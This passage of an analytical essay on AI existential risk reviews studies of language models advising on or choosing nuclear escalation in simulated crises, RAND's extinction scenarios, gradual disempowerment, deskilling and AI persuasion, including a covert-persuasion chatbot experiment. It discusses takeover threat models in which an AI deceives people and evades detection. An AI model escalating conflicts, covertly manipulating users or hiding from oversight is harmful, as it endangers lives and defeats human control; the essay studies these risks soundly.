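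AI adds speed and a new source of errors that leaders may have no time to check. The main safeguard is human control over launches. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the paper notes that language models could still influence the assessments and options that reach those people. A president could therefore personally order a launch because of a mistaken AI-written summary without breaking the pledge.

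To see what such advice might look like, the team had experts write 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Eight language models each answered thousands of versions of the scenarios, with different countries making the decision, and answered each version five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Google's Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

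The inconsistency of the advice may matter as much as its aggressiveness. The five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. A general who asked once would get a confident recommendation and might not know that asking again could produce a different one. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three did so more often when the researchers added sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike.

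In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found much more escalation when models played against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used at least tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

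Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and miscommunication. In one case, the rule turned GPT-5.2's choice of a nuclear campaign limited to military targets into all-out war. GPT-5.2 was also far more aggressive in scenarios with a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a time limit but in only 17% of its open-ended games. The deadlines came with different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the plot.

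The two experiments' rates differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model that chose nuclear use on 1.9% of turns, independently each time, would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 26% of games of that length. Payne's rates are still two or three times that, so the contest itself probably mattered too. Every game had a winner, which may have made backing down look like simple failure.

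Neither experiment shows how real governments would behave with AI advisers. The models received only a few paragraphs about invented crises, and no real lives were at stake. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. It found that the models could respond more aggressively than the experts, as Jensen and colleagues report. Still, the two experiments give good reason to doubt that a model will reliably urge restraint, and to test any system used in a crisis repeatedly and under time pressure.

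AI can also control weapons directly. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Such weapons could speed up a war until commanders lose track of it, or start one by firing on the wrong target. To cause extinction on their own, they would have to find people everywhere on Earth and keep running as the factories and power stations that supplied them shut down.

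In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the talks' final report watered down, but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules. The report left room for stronger action at a review conference in November 2026, which the ICRC called a key opportunity to start negotiating a new protocol. Rules on weapons that fire without human intervention would probably not cover a system that only advises a leader, so even a strong treaty might leave much of the risk of AI-related nuclear war in place.

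### Attacks on power, water and communications

In a cyberattack on infrastructure, the attacker finds a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, water supply or payment system, then uses it to take control of the system and damage it or shut it down. Services that depend on that system then fail too. Without electricity, pumps stop, fuel stations close and hospitals run on generators until their fuel is gone. AI could help an attacker find flaws faster and attack many targets at once, work that now takes a large team. AI may also create new weak points. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if many essential institutions rely on the same AI models, one failure could affect all of them at once.

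Turning an outage into an existential catastrophe is much harder. Grids and water systems differ from country to country, operators can run some equipment by hand, and engineers begin repairs at once. An attacker would have to keep services down almost everywhere for months while people tried to restore them. If an attack cut off these services in a country of 50 million people for a year and half of them died, it would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it would kill about 0.3% of the world's population, and unaffected countries could send help. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from a local failure to a permanent outcome needs its own evidence, and for cyberattacks there is little evidence for the later steps.

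Cyberattacks are more likely to contribute to an existential catastrophe indirectly, by triggering a war or worsening a pandemic that would cause most of the deaths. A state that found intruders in its missile-warning network might conclude that an attack was about to begin. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* suggests that a country might also be more inclined to strike first if it gained better access to its rival's secrets. A cyberattack that caused a long blackout during a pandemic would slow vaccine production and make it harder to warn people.

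### The balance of offence and defence

AI can help defenders as well as attackers, and its effect on the risk depends on which it helps more. Strategists call this the balance of offence and defence. In the earlier example, a tenfold rise in the number of capable people made an attempt almost ten times as likely in a given year. If better defences also cut the share of attempts that succeed to a tenth of what it was, the chance of a successful attack would stay about the same.

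Someone attacking with a biological weapon can choose the time, the place and the pathogen, so defenders have to prepare for many possibilities. But the attacker must succeed at every step, and defenders may need to interrupt only one. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND exercises about how governments might respond to an AI-assisted biological threat. The proposals included monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, watching for outbreaks and strengthening intelligence work. Defence becomes slower once a disease is spreading widely. AI might design a vaccine in days, but factories still have to make billions of doses and health workers have to deliver them.

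Defenders of software can move faster because a fix is easy to copy. The same AI system can find a flaw for an attacker to exploit or for an engineer to fix, and the engineer's fix can reach millions of computers within hours. But a water plant that runs old control equipment may be unable to install it for months. Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage therefore depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the owner can act. Defenders could gain some time by getting access to a powerful model before attackers can use anything similar.

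Better defences against nuclear weapons can make countries less safe. A shield that could shoot down most of a rival's missiles would weaken deterrence in the same way as the missile-tracking systems that worried Zwetsloot and Dafoe, even if its owner saw it as purely defensive.

To prevent extinction, defences need only protect some people, which is much easier than protecting everyone. A country that lost most of its cities might still have isolated towns with food and clean water, and an attacker would have to overcome all such refuges to end humanity.

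### RAND's test of three ways to kill everyone

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that has long worked on nuclear strategy, examined this problem in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one that would prove them wrong. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. The researchers asked whether AI could succeed if it tried, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

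The RAND researchers first considered three ways AI might cause nuclear war. A government might deliberately include AI in its decision-making, disinformation or false technical data might deceive the people with authority to launch, or AI might take control of the weapons without authorisation. Even if all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads exploded, Vermeer writes, some people would probably survive. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report concludes that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

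The team was less certain about disease. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. That figure assumes that everyone catches the disease, so any community that avoided infection would add to the number of survivors. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, but an AI would then have to find and kill the groups that had isolated themselves. By that time, the power stations and data centres it depended on would probably have shut down. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

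The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Vermeer and colleagues did not expect ordinary climate change to cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can also make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer and colleagues call this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their own hypothesis, though they say AI's role is unclear. Someone would have to run a vast chemical industry while hiding its purpose from international monitors.

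Accounts of the study differ on which route it found most dangerous. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists climate change among the unlikely routes and pandemics as the bigger threat. This is fair for carbon dioxide but overlooks stronger greenhouse gases. Of the three scenarios, heating had the clearest physical means of killing everyone, though AI's role was clearer in the disease scenario. The passages quoted in The Sociable make a firmer physical case that heating could kill everyone than that disease could, but they do not rank the two by probability.

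To exterminate humanity in any of the scenarios, an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection, and be able to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer believes the attempt would fail if any one of the four were missing. He does not consider it absurd that someone might build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. But he opposes shutting down AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger.

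If a person uses an obedient AI to attack humanity, that person can supply the objective, but the other three requirements mostly remain. The attacker would still need factories or laboratories, a way to hide the work, and people or machines to keep hunting survivors after the economy had collapsed. The report also found that extinction was not plausible in any of the scenarios unless someone intended it. If this is right, an accidental nuclear war could kill billions and bring down civilisation but would be very unlikely to kill everyone. The risk of extinction would come mainly from people who wanted it, and they are far fewer than the governments that might enter a war by mistake.

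### Unknown routes and partial destruction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, which objects that the study gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. A system much more intelligent than the researchers might find a method they have not thought of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues similarly, against another sceptic, that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

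The Observatory also argues that an attacker who wants control does not need to kill everyone first. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. Once an AI, or a group of people using one, controlled the world, it could take as long as it liked to bring about extinction. The Dutch comparison is limited because a German army was already inside the country, and no comparable invasion could occupy every country at once. But it does show that the number of people a weapon can kill may understate how much power its owner can gain.

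Vermeer and colleagues could reply that they deliberately chose a narrow question. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us", because the team wanted to take claims of extinction literally. One commenter on the Observatory's post defended the limited scope on these grounds, and another asked the critics to name a specific method the study had missed. The hypothesis was about scenarios that people can describe, so pointing to unknown methods cannot refute it.

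This reply makes the study's findings easier to defend but less useful. Examining three scenarios cannot rule out other routes to extinction, and an inability to describe a danger is weak evidence of safety when the technology is changing quickly. But the mere possibility of unknown weapons is no guide to how likely they are. A government preparing for AI-assisted attacks could reasonably treat the study as evidence that nuclear war alone probably would not cause extinction, but not as evidence that the total risk of extinction is close to zero.

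The objection about control concerns a different hazard. If a dictator used weapons to conquer the world and kept most people alive, the catastrophe would be a lasting tyranny, and how long it lasted would depend on how well the regime held on to power. The study's figures for blast, soot and infection have little bearing on that.

### Whether a collapse could be permanent

Even if no weapon killed everyone, the survivors might never rebuild. If a disease left 800,000 people alive, and the same share survived in every country, a country of 10 million would have about 1,000 people left. Many of them would be alone or far from anyone who could run a power station or make antibiotics, and machines would rust while people learned to grow food by hand.

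A surviving population of 800,000 growing by 1% a year would return to 8 billion in about 930 years. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a recovered civilisation would not need the same institutions and technologies as the old one.

The long recovery would itself be dangerous. According to the RAND report, a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction might follow even if enough people had survived the original attack. A small yearly risk would add up over centuries. If each year of the 930-year recovery carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would finish off the survivors, they would have about a 9% chance of dying out before their numbers recovered. The yearly figure is invented, and the risk would probably fall as the population grew and spread.

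The shortages of fuel and ore that Bostrom described could also hinder the survivors' recovery. Ruined cities would contain large amounts of refined metal, but it is unclear whether this would make up for the missing fuel. A collapse would therefore very likely last for generations, but this alone would not make it permanent.

Permanent harm is easier to explain when the weapon keeps doing damage. A RAND study of extreme biological scenarios considered a pathogen that reproduces and persists in the environment. Such a pathogen could infect each new generation of survivors. Gases that heated the planet for a thousand years could have a similar effect if they left only small habitable areas. By contrast, a nuclear winter would eventually end, and engineers could repair a wrecked power grid if enough of them survived.

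## Could people depend on AI so much that they can no longer govern themselves?

Enfeeblement is the loss of self-government through dependence on machines. Discussions of it often conflate three changes: individuals lose skills, people lose their economic importance, and institutions stop answering to the public. Each can happen without the others, so anyone who argues that office workers' loss of skills could leave humanity powerless has to explain how one change leads to the next.

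### From lost skills to lost control

People lose skills when they stop practising them. An accountant who lets AI prepare every tax return for ten years may no longer be able to prepare one herself or notice a mistake. This alone would not make her economically unimportant, since she might find well-paid work advising clients. She could also keep her skills and still lose her job to a system that cost a hundredth of her fee. Lost skills would end people's economic importance only if the loss covered nearly all paid work and AI could also do whatever new work people turned to. Losing skills would speed up the decline in people's economic importance mainly by making them worse at checking AI's work, which is one of the jobs they might otherwise have kept.

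Losing economic importance would not automatically cost people political control either. Retired people produce little, yet politicians court them because they vote, and shareholders who do no work can dismiss a company's directors. Votes, property rights and the threat of unrest would also have to lose their force before institutions stopped answering to people who no longer worked. Oil gives some reason to worry, because countries whose governments are funded by natural resources rather than their citizens' work tend to have worse institutions and more inequality, a pattern known as the resource curse. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in who funds them.

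### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that all of these protections could weaken together. They reason that institutions have served people partly because they needed them. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. If AI can fill these roles, institutions lose a practical reason to treat people well, even if nobody wishes them harm.

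The economy would probably change first. Companies would replace workers with cheaper AI systems, and later replace the managers who decide what to produce and where to invest. People would lose their wages and their say in what the economy is for.

The state would then depend less on its citizens. A long general strike could bankrupt a government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, but a government that gets 95% from taxes on AI companies can wait for the strikers to give up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the argument relies on AI-enhanced security forces to prevent a revolution. A government that no longer needed human soldiers would not have to worry about them refusing to fire on a crowd.

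Culture is the least obvious part of the argument. Until now, beliefs that stopped people from working or having children have tended to die out with the people who held them. That limit would disappear once human labour was unnecessary, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay otherwise critical of the theory, calls a great point. AI systems could also write most of the articles, songs and political arguments. An ideology that was bad for people, such as the belief that AI ought to replace humanity, could then spread without weakening the societies that adopted it.

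Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. People without wages have less money for parties, newspapers and lawsuits. A government that can ignore them is less likely to tax AI companies on their behalf, and it could use AI to shape public opinion so that opponents struggle to organise. In a reply to the essay, one of the theory's proponents says the most worrying possibility is that people come to believe they should hand power to AI as quickly as they can. But the same connections could protect people. The essay asks why the economy, the state and culture, which currently serve people fairly well, would not keep one another that way. Citizens with money can fund newspapers, and newspapers can expose officials who neglect citizens. Feedback strengthens whatever trend is under way, so the theory also needs a cause that starts the decline and sustains it.

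Competition is thought to push companies to leave decisions to AI, because a company that keeps people involved may lose customers to a rival whose AI decides faster. Armies and governments face similar pressure from one another.

People may feel this pressure well before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first compete with teams that combine a human and an AI. If the human mostly accepts the AI's judgement, the team's work may express values that people working without AI would not endorse, but the team will still win the business if it is also faster.

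Medicine already offers a small example of why an employer might want to remove people from a decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4's help and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital manager who saw only these scores would have little reason to keep the doctor involved. But the cases were written descriptions, so the trial does not show that GPT-4 could replace a doctor at the bedside.

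Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. They add that the process could end in extinction, because people need a lot of land, energy and food, and institutions that no longer needed people might use those resources for other things.

### What studies of skill loss have found

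The most direct evidence that AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

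Other results from the same study are less alarming. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and the drop in the average number of all adenomas was too small to rule out chance. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a specialist review of the study, warns that statistical adjustment may not have fully removed the differences between patients in the two periods. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. If the decline is real, it may be because doctors search less actively when they expect help. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI detection.

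A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced group did about as well at the end as at the beginning. But they had also gained many months of practice by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

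Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. Their study's 95% range for experienced doctors runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds. A modest lasting loss is therefore possible. A loss as large as the 31% drop in odds that Budzyń and colleagues estimated looks unlikely, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

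Even a real loss of skill may be worth accepting while the AI is working. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. A hospital that gave up AI to preserve its doctors' skills would probably miss more adenomas in the meantime, so sensible decisions can deepen dependence.

Evidence on learning with chatbots is thinner. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people wrote essays, some using ChatGPT. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity showed the least engagement among the ChatGPT users. This is to be expected when a machine does part of the work, and it does not show that they later wrote or reasoned worse. To test that, researchers would have to compare long-term chatbot users, working without the chatbot, with similar people who had never used it.

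People can also give up their judgement without losing any skill. In experiments that Sánchez reviews, doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, doctors who had been trained in how AI works still followed its mistaken advice. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, which cannot show how large or lasting the effects are.

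*Who's in Charge?* looks for something similar in everyday use of AI assistants, which it calls situational disempowerment. This happens when deferring to an assistant distorts what people believe, leads them to value judgements that are not really their own, or changes how they act as a result. Merely following advice doesn't count, as when a patient accepts a correct diagnosis from a chatbot. The paper describes gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and pervasive condition, to which many cases of situational disempowerment might contribute.

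None of these studies comes close to showing a loss of self-government. They measure how people perform one task or respond to one adviser, over months or a few years. Citizens can govern themselves without knowing how to examine a bowel or run a power station, but they must be able to tell whether the people and machines that do these jobs are serving them, and to replace those that are not. Evidence of a loss of self-government would have to show a lasting decline in this ability across a whole population, and that institutions responded less to the public as a result.

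### Earlier machines and organised resistance

Earlier waves of automation did not end self-rule. Over the two centuries after factories began to replace craftsmen, many countries gave the vote to people who had never had it. Workers also resisted automation, and Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In his view, theories of gradual disempowerment wrongly treat the public as passive and include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people who lose their jobs to AI will form unions and political movements, and that skilled professionals may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Screenwriters in the United States had already bargained over the use of AI by 2023.

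Jedlička also doubts that the process would be global. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's ruling party tightly controls the economy, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and have different effects. If even a few large countries kept their people in charge, humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

The main reply is that industrial machines replaced some kinds of work but still needed people to run them. Factory owners could not make cloth without workers, so strikes were effective. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. If AI could do almost every job, including policing, a strike would cost employers very little. Countries that limited automation might also fall behind economically and militarily, and then have to choose between following their rivals and depending on them.

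Both sides may be right about different periods. Resistance is likely to be strongest while many people still have labor to withhold. If they win lasting protections during that time, they could keep political power even after the economy stops needing their work. If resistance comes later, or fails, the history of industrial protest is less reassuring. Jedlička's criticism suggests that people are unlikely to lose power gradually without resisting, but they could also resist openly and lose.

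### Whether loyal AI would protect its users

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would keep control if their AI systems were truly loyal. Wages might disappear, but people would still own companies, land and shares, and their AI systems could invest for them as well as any rival could. Producers of culture would still have to please human customers. Presidents and chief executives would have truthful advisers far more intelligent than any human, who would warn them if they were about to lose power. Only a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies, so they could probably agree to stop. The essay offers a guess that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

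Defenders of the theory replied that income from property is less secure than it looks, because ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on investments may have nothing left. Owners can also keep formal title while losing control. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, although he has little say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the comparison may fit a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

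It also matters whom the AI systems are loyal to. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they did not shape. If the systems serve the president personally, they could turn a republic into a dictatorship. The essay asks why officials in the first case would not notice the problem and change the systems' instructions. One answer is that leaders today often choose advisers who tell them what they want to hear. Companies might similarly sell AI that avoids unwelcome truths because customers prefer it. The essay tries to make the strongest case for this argument and finds it more convincing than expected, but still does not consider the threat major.

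Loyal AI advisers might also fail to get rivals to agree. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the theory's proponents imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, but they might instead compete to make threats that can't be withdrawn, or fear that a complicated treaty would eventually leave their own side powerless. He says he isn't sure which would happen, and that it depends on whether such conflicts become easier or harder to settle as everyone gets smarter together.

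The case for loyal AI is strongest for people who already have wealth or office, because they could act on its good advice. Most people own little. A loyal AI could tell an unemployed driver exactly how his government was neglecting him, but it could not give him anything to bargain with. The essay accepts that wealth and political influence could become extremely concentrated in this way, without anyone deliberately seizing power. On this evidence, well-aligned AI greatly reduces the chance that all humans lose control, but does much less to protect the majority.

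### Whether voters could reverse course

A decline that takes decades gives people time to notice it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a discussion of the theory on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to please AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people will understand the problem better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help solve it. But an AI-assisted coup might be impossible to undo by the time anyone noticed it. The essay concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

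People might live well while losing influence, which would be harder to campaign against than starvation. Voters who had free housing, good medical care and endless entertainment might see no reason to change anything. AI-made culture could also affect what they wanted, so that even an accurate vote would reflect preferences that AI systems had helped to create. A party that won on a promise to restore human control would still need officials, police and AI systems to carry out its orders.

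Reversal would also become harder with time. Jedlička describes how early choices can become hard to undo because people build so much around them, as happened when Britain settled on a standard railway gauge in 1846. With AI, the main obstacle would be lost skills. If a country had trained no tax inspectors, engineers or judges for 40 years, a new government could not simply switch off its AI systems and return to the old arrangements. It would need to keep the systems running while it trained people to replace them, possibly for a decade or more, and its rivals could take advantage of the disruption.

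Elections are therefore a good safeguard early in the process but become a weak one near the end. Waiting for clear evidence is reasonable only if it arrives while governments still depend on voters and enough people can still do the essential work. Nobody knows how long that period would last. Countries could probably extend it by continuing to train people for some jobs that AI could do more cheaply, but they would then have to pay for skills they seldom used.

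### When dependence becomes an existential catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki set two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who survive. These people must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of regaining it. Influence here means the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates. Heavy use of AI does not meet either condition by itself.

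People can depend on AI without being disempowered. In a society where AI runs the farms, hospitals and ministries and almost nobody works, people still govern themselves if they can elect a government that gives the systems new goals, and if enough of them understand the systems to check that the change has worked. Daily life could look identical in a society where elections change nothing and nobody knows how to run anything without AI, but people there would be disempowered. If that condition is permanent, it may be an existential catastrophe even though everyone is comfortable.

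A calculation like the one Greaves applies to a global dictatorship shows how much the possibility of recovery matters. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, and a comfortable but powerless one is worth 40 because people can never correct its mistakes or pursue anything better. The expected value of the future is 94 if people have a 90% chance of taking back control and 40.6 if they have a 1% chance, even though their present lives are the same in both cases.

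The result depends heavily on the invented value of 40. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could itself be a grave mistake. If life under such systems were worth 95, humanity would lose very little by this measure if it gave up control forever. Kulveit and colleagues are much more pessimistic. According to Jedlička, they compare people in the most extreme version of their scenario to cattle on an industrial farm. Whether permanent powerlessness is an existential catastrophe therefore depends partly on how well the systems in charge would treat people, and partly on whether self-government is valuable for its own sake.

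Losing a sense of purpose is a different problem from losing control. Grey and Segerie describe "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for a reason to live, in which people are safe and prosperous but feel useless because AI does everything better. People could feel this way and still govern themselves, or be content after losing all control. Only losing control would prevent them from changing their situation if they came to regret it.

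It may be hard to tell whether people could still take back control from AI, because a legal power can survive long after anyone could realistically use it. British monarchs still have the formal right to refuse a bill that Parliament has passed, but none has done so since 1708. A parliament's right to overrule or switch off the AI systems that ran its country could become equally theoretical. One test would be to have people occasionally run a ministry or a power grid without AI for a few weeks.

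## Could AI destroy a society's ability to tell what is true?

People who depend on AI can still govern themselves if they can find out when it is failing them. They would lose that safeguard if AI eroded their ability to tell what is true. They might believe falsehoods because there are too many to check, or because AI-generated arguments for them are very persuasive. They might all repeat the same mistakes because they rely on the same AI system, or they might stop believing anything, even true claims.

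### How people could lose track of the truth

When false content is easy to produce, it overwhelms the people who check it. An editor who can check 20 claims a day can cope with 25, but if AI lets forgers send her 2,000, she has to ignore almost all of them or publish some unchecked. Her readers can't do the checking for her. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review of 30 studies, found that people's accuracy at telling AI-made text, images and voices from human ones was mostly close to chance. Grey and Segerie argue that even good methods of verification might make little difference, because checking would take more time or money than most people would spend. But a forger who makes a thousand times as many articles does not get a thousand times as many readers, since people have limited time and many stick to sources they know.

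AI can persuade people without forging anything, by tailoring its arguments to each person. A chatbot can ask a farmer why he opposes a trade agreement, answer his objection and continue for as long as he replies, whereas a leaflet gives every voter the same reasons. A political party could run millions of these conversations at once, using AI that does exactly what the party wants. Grey and Segerie add that AI may be especially persuasive to people who have come to treat it as a friend.

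Relying on a few AI systems creates a different problem, because people's mistakes no longer cancel out. Suppose 101 citizens vote on a factual question and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow the same AI system, which is also right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. A system that was right 99% of the time would be more reliable than their independent vote, but its mistakes would go unnoticed because nobody would be judging independently.

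Whoever runs a popular AI system can also change the answers it gives to all its users at once. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recall in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The claims were easy to spot because they were so out of place. Grey and Segerie also fear that AI could make different content for each person until people no longer share a reality. A system could do both by repeating one factual error to everyone while flattering each user's politics.

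When people become generally distrustful, they reject real evidence because it could be fake. This gives liars an excuse, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Suppose a video shows a minister taking a bribe, and a voter previously thought there was a 10% chance he was corrupt. If such videos appear for half of corrupt ministers and 1 in 200 honest ones, she should now be about 92% sure he is corrupt. If forgery becomes so easy that they appear for 1 in 5 honest ministers, the same video should make her only about 22% sure. Her reasoning is correct even if the video is real, and the minister may well keep his job. Grey and Segerie describe an extreme form of this, "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people stop looking for the truth because checking seems futile.

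### What the persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments. In the three that measured opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win a £1,000 prize. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and AI shifted it by a further 4.6 points.

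Most of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which suggests that AI wins mainly by supplying more information. The information did not have to be accurate. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false.

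AI also shifted opinion 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

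Velez and colleagues tested whether a company could use this ability covertly. They recruited registered voters in three American states to use a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the topic naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and participants in one of those groups each had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

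Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% range of -1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from chance. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points. These percentage points measure the share of people who supported the payment, so they are not comparable with the points on Hackenburg and colleagues' scale.

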